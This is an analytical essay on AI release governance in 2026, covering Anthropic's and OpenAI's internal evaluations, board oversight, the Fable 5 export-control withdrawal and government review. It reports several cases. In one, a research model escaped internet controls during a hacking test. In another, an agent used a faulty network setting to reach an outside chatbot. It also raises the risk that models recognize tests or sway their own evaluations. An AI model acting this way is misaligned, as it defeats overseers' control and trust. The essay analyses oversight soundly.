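When Anthropic reviewed the first year of its policy in October 2024, it found that some of its tests had left out basic ways of getting a model to show its full ability, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Leaving these out can make a dangerous model look harmless. If a model succeeds at a harmful task in 10 percent of attempts, a single attempt will usually fail, but ten independent attempts have about a 65 percent chance of at least one success.

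Anthropic said the internal report had disclosed these limits and that the risk of having seriously underestimated its models was low, and it began tracking such gaps. It had also finished one round of tests three days late, so it lengthened the interval between rounds from three months to six to avoid rushed work. The longer interval probably improves each test, but a model has more time to become dangerous before the next one.

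Directors can lack information too. OpenAI's board removed Altman in November 2023, and he returned within days. Helen Toner, a director who had voted to remove him, said in a 2024 podcast interview that the board had learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter. She also said Altman had repeatedly given the directors inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. Bret Taylor, who became chairman after the dispute, responded that an outside law firm had found the removal was not based on concerns about product safety.

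Taylor's answer was about why the directors acted, and it doesn't settle whether their information was accurate. Later in 2024, OpenAI made the Safety and Security Committee an independent board committee, chaired by Zico Kolter, a computer scientist from Carnegie Mellon University.

The Hugging Face incident of July 2026 exposed a different gap, this time in monitoring. During an internal test of hacking ability, a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release got around the controls meant to keep it off the internet. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledges that the company's monitoring had concentrated on the work it considered most dangerous and had not covered every training run or other use in which models had tools.

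OpenAI's executives could not have weighed a risk that nobody was measuring. The company paused some training for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold. It extended monitoring to all reinforcement learning and all tests in which its stronger models use tools. Staff are supposed to pause the work if they can't rule out a serious breach within 30 minutes of an alert. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing cost of running the models it covers.

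An incident on September 20 soon tested these measures. An AI agent in training used a faulty network setting to send questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but staff took two and a half hours to stop the job. OpenAI then halted the training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1. It later reported that it could stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of being told to.

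Both episodes concerned research rather than public release, and OpenAI disclosed them itself. They still show that executives were willing to accept long and expensive delays after something had gone wrong, but they are weaker evidence about whether the same executives would delay a model because of a warning alone.

### Models that help test models

AI models now help produce the evidence about AI models. Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 discloses that staff short of time used the model to fix the software for its own evaluations and to analyze the results. The company noted that a model with bad aims could use such work to influence its own tests, but did not think this was a significant danger with Opus 4.6.

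Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes a review of the risk assessment by the company's model Claude. Claude can read the whole report quickly and may well find errors that people missed. But if Claude has a flaw that also makes it a poor judge of that flaw, its approval adds little assurance.

Automated systems also look for weaknesses in safeguards. Anthropic set a goal of building a system that could find as many ways around its biological weapons filters as the hundreds of people in its reward program. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company met this goal in October 2026, almost three months early. Anthropic set the goal, designed the comparison and graded the result, so an outside check would make the claim more persuasive.

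Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* warns that models widely used inside AI companies may get a chance to manipulate both the training of their successors and the evidence about whether those successors are safe. It recommends that once AI systems do much of the research behind a risk assessment, analysts consider carefully whether key evidence is suspect.

A capable model could in principle influence its own evaluation by behaving well only when it recognizes a test. Presidents did not have this problem. General Sweeney might shade his estimate of an air strike, but the aircraft had no influence on it. The August Risk Report lists among its limitations the possibility that models notice tests more often than Anthropic believes. Executives who question their staff closely would not discover this behavior if the staff had been misled too.

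### Safeguards that all end in release

Comparing release decisions with military ones is an argument by analogy, because the evidence about framing comes from presidents, students and shoppers rather than AI executives. That evidence can suggest where to look for problems, but not how often they occur.

In 2009, General McChrystal's three options for Afghanistan offered different numbers of troops for the same purpose. A company could similarly give its executives a choice of light, moderate or heavy safeguards, all followed by a release. The list would have no option for an executive who thought the model should not be released. If the staff wanted moderate safeguards, the compromise effect might also steer executives toward them.

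OpenAI's handling of Astra shows how a policy can lead toward such a list. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level, a conclusion it had come to only the night before. By September 1 it had decided that Astra did meet the threshold. With the right tools, the model could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

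Astra was the first model OpenAI had placed at that level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that the rating requires stronger safeguards during development and before release. The highest danger rating thus changed the conditions for release, but release remained the aim, and OpenAI has since released the model.

Stronger safeguards may have been the right answer. A model that finds security flaws can also help defenders fix them, so keeping it from everyone would deprive defenders of that help. OpenAI also delayed much of its work on Astra while moving that work to better-protected systems. Nothing here shows that staff hid an alternative. The concern is that when a policy specifies the safeguards for each danger level, staff have a reason to work on those safeguards, but nobody in particular has a reason to work out the alternative.

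The companies do have alternatives with different purposes. OpenAI offers its Daybreak program for computer defense and its Rosalind model for biology only to experts it has vetted. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI also launched GPT-5.6 in stages, first to trusted partners at the US government's request and then to the public on July 9. An executive can therefore ask for a detailed plan for restricted access and expect staff to know how to write one.

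### Launch dates and competitors as the fallback

In the referendum model, the proposer gains power when the fallback is bad. A company's formal fallback is usually safe, because a model that does not pass its review is not released. But a launch date can make release the fallback in practice. Once a company has told customers when to expect a model, bought computing power for it and planned its advertising, the release will go ahead unless somebody stops it. The burden of persuasion then falls on the safety staff who want a delay, rather than on the people who favor release.

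Competition makes the fallback look even worse. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, the world could end up less safe. The least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this has not happened yet but is likely enough to prepare for.

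Executives who accept this argument will tolerate a more harmful release than they otherwise would. The argument may be correct, but it also suits any company that wants to release a model, and each competitor can make it about the others. Because a general claim that others will go ahead justifies almost any release at any time, executives can test the argument by asking which rival would release what in the next three months, and how much a three-month delay would change.

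To limit the problem, Anthropic aims to follow its stricter recommendations when it can be confident that the other relevant developers are doing so too. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that whether people lose control of a model depends partly on whether its developers are willing or required to hold it back when something looks wrong. A requirement that covered every developer would make waiting a better fallback, because a company that waited would lose less to the others.

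### Estimates in words

Taylor gave Kennedy a percentage for the air strike on Cuba. The headings in Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report state the company's main judgments in words instead. Anthropic considers it "very unlikely" that its models have severe, general and undetected bad aims, and "somewhat likely" that its protections would prevent a catastrophe if they did.

Two directors could read these phrases very differently and both approve the report without noticing that they disagree. If one takes them to mean 1 percent and 70 percent, the chance of a hidden problem that the protections fail to stop is 0.3 percent. If the other takes them to mean 10 percent and 55 percent, the chance is 4.5 percent, fifteen times as high.

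The "very unlikely" judgment rests on four supporting claims. Two, based on earlier models and on tests of the current ones, are stated only as "unlikely." The other two, based on deliberately flawed training experiments and on how Anthropic trained the models, are stated as "somewhat unlikely." Several weak pieces of evidence can justify a strong conclusion if they are independent, but they add much less if they share an assumption, as the two calculations behind McChrystal's 40,000 troops did. For example, if models can recognize tests, both the current tests and the record of earlier models become less reassuring.

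Numbers would not solve all of this, because no company has a long enough record of models with hidden bad aims to calculate a rate. A figure such as 0.3 percent could suggest a precision that nobody has. In February 2026, Anthropic admitted that it was getting harder to rule out with confidence that a model had crossed one of its danger thresholds, and that doing so took judgments "more subjective than we would like." It wrote a separate report on the risk of sabotage to avoid depending on those judgments alone.

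A range would show directors the uncertainty without false precision. If the range came with its main cause, as in "between 0.1 and 5 percent, mainly because we can't tell how often the model recognizes a test," directors could also see which further test was worth a delay. The Risk Report already sets out its claims separately and lists reasons why they might be wrong, so a director can reject one claim and ask how that affects the rest.

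### How executives differ from presidents

Obama and Bush disagreed with their commanders about how many troops to send, but AI executives and developers often both want a release, which brings in money and attention and lets them see their work in use. An executive may therefore get the outcome they wanted even when developers offer only a few options.

If an executive and the developers want the same thing, the conflict is between the company and the people outside it who would suffer from a mistake. This weakens one part of the analogy with military staff, because the developers may not be steering the executive at all. It also removes a protection, because the executive has less reason to question the developers' estimates. Anthropic's recommendations for the most capable systems include controls that would keep even a chief executive from getting around the rules on how to use a model.

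Developers also disagree with one another. Safety researchers inside a company may want a delay that the product staff oppose, as Generals Cartwright and Petraeus disagreed over Afghanistan. An executive who hears from both groups separately is better placed to decide than one who gets a single recommendation the groups have already negotiated.

Technical knowledge also favors executives. Amodei has worked in AI since 2014, and an executive with that background can notice that a test allowed the model only one attempt and ask for ten, which gives the executive more real authority. The advantage is smaller for executives who came from business and for directors with other full-time jobs. Even an expert can't repeat hundreds of tests before a launch.

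Presidents decide on major wars a few times at most, while the leading AI companies release several models a year. Executives can therefore compare their teams' past estimates with what users did, and learn which teams are usually too optimistic. A president who has just taken office has no such record of the commanders' estimates.

However, learning from experience works less well when the models being judged keep changing. A team that was right about three weak models may be wrong about a much stronger fourth. The rules change too. Anthropic put five versions of its policy into effect between February and July 2026. Frequent decisions also leave less time to check each one.

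Executives can sometimes undo a release. If a company runs a model on its own computers, it can add filters, limit access or switch the model off. OpenAI paused internal use of a new model after incidents in which the model worked around controls. An early mistake is therefore easier to correct than it was for Johnson to withdraw the troops he had sent to Vietnam, and a small release can be a sensible way to learn.

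Switching off a model does not eliminate a pathogen that someone used it to design, or recover data that someone used it to steal. A company that has published a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, cannot recall the copies. A model is also harder to withdraw once millions of customers rely on it. An option described as reversible should come with an account of who would notice the harm, how fast they could act, and what they could no longer undo.

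An executive can usually overrule the staff with less political risk than a president. A company's safety team lacks the generals' standing with the public, and the executive can dismiss its members. An executive can therefore ignore a warning more easily than Obama could ignore McChrystal, which makes it more important to protect employees who speak up. At OpenAI, any employee can propose that the company disclose an incident, and if people disagree, the Safety Advisory Group decides. In March 2026, Anthropic announced more channels for reporting breaches of its policy and a way to ask informally about a possible breach.

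Companies could also keep the kind of evidence that historians lack for most presidential decisions. Anthropic plans to keep records of all critical work on developing its AI, and to have AI systems search them for security threats and other problems. If those records included early drafts of risk reports and release plans, an outside reviewer could see which options the staff dropped and whether an estimate changed after someone set the launch date.

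## Governments reviewing AI models with information from their developers

Government officials who review an AI model depend on private companies for most of what they know about it. Unlike a general, who works for the president and has to carry out orders, a developer has its own customers, investors and competitors. In 2026 the Trump administration intervened in releases by two American developers and then in their research on encryption, and much of its reasoning is still secret.

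### A voluntary framework

On June 2, 2026, Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave several departments 60 days to design a voluntary framework for the most capable models. A developer can ask whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model." If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, whom the developer and the government choose together.

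The director of the National Security Agency, the government's main code-breaking agency, decides which models the framework covers, based on classified tests of their hacking ability. Officials therefore estimate at least this ability themselves, but they can test only the models that developers choose to show them.

According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a lobbying firm's summary, a draft from May gave officials up to 90 days to review a model, while some in the industry wanted 14. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, less time lowers the chance that officials learn something the developer has not told them.

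As written, the order gave officials no way to stop a release. It states that nothing in the section on model releases authorizes mandatory licensing. The law firm King & Spalding quotes a White House post saying the government was not overseeing AI models, because such "overreach" would chill free speech and innovation.

The government already had another group of testers, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the Commerce Department. Anthropic and OpenAI have let CAISI test models before release since 2024, also voluntarily, and many other leading developers agreed to do so in 2026, according to the James Madison Institute, a think tank.

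### Three days from launch to withdrawal

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. The two share one underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos had fewer and went only to selected partners working on computer defense. In the weeks before the launch, Anthropic tested Fable's safeguards with the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private firms.

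The information that led to the withdrawal came from another company, Amazon, which sells access to Anthropic's models. Its researchers found a "jailbreak," a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards, and Amazon told Anthropic. On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on a call with White House officials about something else, and they encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to Fortune (2026). Another Fortune (2026) article cites a source who said the government had asked Amazon for its opinion of the model.

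The next day, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed a letter applying export controls, which normally restrict the sale of sensitive technology abroad. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Anthropic now needed a license to give any foreign person access, including its own foreign employees. The Decoder reports that Anthropic refused an earlier request and then had 90 minutes to comply with the order.

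The letter seemed to allow a middle option, in which Americans could keep using the models. But Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for everyone. Either officials expected a partial restriction because they didn't know this, and Anthropic could have told them, or they knowingly ordered a full withdrawal without saying so.

Officials also seem to have had no comparison with other models. The Amazon researchers had prompted Fable to identify software flaws, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) lists eight other models, including some from competitors, that could write the same demonstration. If that is right, withdrawing Fable did little to hinder attackers. Government testers could have run the same prompts on other models before the order, probably within a day or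 two.

Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Katie Moussouris, the head of a security company, also thought the response was "way out of line" with the report, though Anthropic had shown her the report. Officials may have had other evidence. The news site Semafor reported that they suspected a group linked to China had already used the jailbreak, but Semafor could not establish why. Anthropic said the White House had not raised Chinese access to Mythos with the company.

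Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that evening, said the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had described the evidence only verbally. S&P Global (2026) reported that a Commerce official, Jeffrey Kessler, later told Congress that other agencies had not formally reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to. Military options normally pass through committees where other departments can question them. A similar committee reviewing the order might have asked how Fable compared with other models, or how Anthropic would identify foreigners.

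### How the models came back

On June 26, the government let a set of American organizations use Mythos again. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored both models the next day. In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99 percent of the time, but it also blocks a larger number of harmless programming requests.

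According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If the government's testers considered the old safeguards strong, either nobody asked them before June 12 or officials gave more weight to something else. CAISI's full results would help settle this, but only Anthropic's one-sentence summary is available.

It is also unclear what persuaded officials to lift the controls, as Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* noted at the time. The reason may have been the new classifier, or Anthropic's promise to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases." Lutnick mentioned that promise in his June 26 letter, which Axios' *Powerful Anthropic model, Fable 5, on track to return soon* (2026) quotes. The Decoder reports that a "lack of seriousness"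 in how Anthropic handled the launch had bothered officials. They may have wanted more say over future models as well as a fix to this one.

### The limited release of GPT-5.6

Also on June 26, OpenAI confirmed that its new GPT-5.6 models would go first to a limited number of organizations that the government had vetted. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) attributes the limited release to pressure from the administration. The public got access on July 9.

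The administration again named the option, and OpenAI already knew how to carry it out because it had other programs for vetted users. The episode resembles the referendum model, with the government as the proposer and the developer as the voter. The request was formally voluntary, but refusing looked risky because OpenAI had just seen Anthropic lose two models overnight. "Companies will not screw with the White House," a person familiar with the Fable order had told Axios two weeks earlier.

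The evidence officials had about GPT-5.6 is less clear. CAISI had an arrangement to test OpenAI's models, but no public information connects its results to the request. PYMNTS reported that Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, told Politico that the government had not hired the experts it needed and was using an "almost vibes-based system." Khan served the other party, but the Fable order does look like the work of people without enough technical staff on hand.

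A fixed two-week delay is much less disruptive than an abrupt withdrawal. It gives testers and selected users time to find problems before millions of people depend on the model. So the request may have been sensible even if the evidence behind it was weak.

### Weaknesses in encryption

In the second half of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI told the government that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, writes that the two companies, and to a lesser extent Google, told the NSA and CAISI that they were making much faster progress than expected. The companies believed they could plausibly break some encryption with enough computing power.

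The administration asked the three companies to pause the work. VandeHei says it is unclear whether all of them did. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report from the following day, cites two unnamed sources who say all three have paused it, Anthropic since October and Google since November.

In the joint statement that Anthropic (2026) published with OpenAI on December 5, the companies say they have restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. They are also adding safeguards so that their models do not help anyone develop new attacks. They agree that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. The statement does not mention a pause, but it doesn't contradict the Reuters sources, because the companies could have accepted a pause reluctantly while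 holding this view.

Officials had trouble describing the danger. On December 2, the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) points out that, on the same day, the NSA and two other offices said there was no immediate and widespread threat. Both statements can be true, because a weakness can be serious before anyone can exploit it. But officials gave the public no timescale that would reconcile them, and Bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply.

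Outsiders could not check either estimate, because neither the companies nor the government named the affected algorithms. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that in the same week, Anthropic announced a theoretical attack on newer encryption designed to resist quantum computers, and independent cryptographers said the attack was not practical. Because Anthropic published this work, other experts could quickly correct an alarming impression. Publishing the more dangerous findings might have helped attackers, so outside experts could not check them in the same way.

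The NSA could probably check the mathematics better than any other agency, so officials depended less on the developers in this case than they had in June. But the NSA breaks codes as well as protecting them, so it has its own interest in who learns of a weakness first. It is considering rules that would give it a first look at significant findings and require security clearances for sensitive work. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the government was right to make such decisions.

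Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, thinks the rules would fail because foreign companies would do the research anyway. One of Reuters' sources said the pause had delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, when some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind. A 60-day pause would use up two-thirds of a 90-day lead if Chinese developers kept working on the problem, but the 90-day estimate is for AI models in general, and the lead in cryptography may be different.

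| Episode | Who named the option | Where the known evidence came from | Role of government testers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Commerce Department | Amazon researchers | Tested Fable's safeguards before launch, and CAISI tested the old and new versions |
| GPT-5.6 | The administration | Unclear | Unclear |
| Encryption research | The administration, at the NSA's urging | The developers' own reports | The NSA had the expertise to check the findings |

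### Should officials rely on developers?

Developers know their models better than anyone else because they trained them and can inspect them in ways outsiders can't. They also have the staff to fix what they find. Anthropic, for example, doubled the number of people working on Fable's safeguards in the month before launch. A government tester with 30 days has to learn much about a model from its developer, and insisting on independent evidence for everything would use up most of that time.

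Officials also need developers to volunteer bad news. Without the companies' reports, the government might have learned about the weaknesses in encryption much later, or from an attack. In Aghion and Tirole's model, subordinates who expect to be overruled put less effort into finding things out. A developer that reports a discovery and then has to stop work for months may likewise put less effort into looking for the next weakness, and may hesitate to report one.

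Voluntary reporting lets developers decide what officials know. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research institute, says voluntary reports have proven insufficient. Arnold wants incident reporting to be mandatory, and wants the government to be able to investigate serious incidents and see more of how companies use models internally. Investigators can ask about things a company left out of its report or did not notice.

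Voluntary cooperation can also let developers shape the standards. After the Fable episode, Anthropic began drafting a common scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score how much a jailbreak adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to find. The first criterion is the comparison that seems to have been missing in June. But if officials adopt the scale, the companies they oversee will have defined what counts as a serious jailbreak.

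Anthropic has also promised government testers earlier access to models and safeguards, computing power, and its own technical staff to work alongside them. This should improve the tests, but it also makes the testers depend on the company for the model, for help understanding it, and for the machines to run the tests on. Congress could reduce that dependence by funding CAISI's staff and computing power directly.

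Amazon's report shows that a third company can supply information that neither the developer nor the government has. But that company may compete with the developer, and Amazon's finding reached the cabinet through a chief executive's phone call before most outside experts could examine it. A second source helps most when someone without a stake in the outcome compares the two accounts. CAISI could have done this on June 11.

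The administration moved further toward self-policing in September, when six AI companies signed an accord at the White House. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Those measures could give executives better information about their own models, but officials would benefit only if the companies shared the results with them.

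### What the government has not published

According to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August but declined to make it public. The think tank, which is critical of the administration, calls the framework voluntary "in name only." Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that the government also did not publish its June 12 letter to Anthropic at the time.

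VandeHei reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models, and that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows. He does not name the models or say what officials found. If he is right, the well-known June cases are a poor guide to how often the government intervenes, because there is no public dispute when a developer quietly changes its plans.

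The government has good reasons to keep some of this secret. A developer that knew the exact hacking tests could train a model to score just below the threshold, and a detailed account of a weakness in encryption could help an attacker. But without revealing the tests, the government could publish who can ask for a delay, what evidence they need, how long a delay can last and how a developer can challenge it. Anthropic, which has an interest in predictable rules, says the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law.
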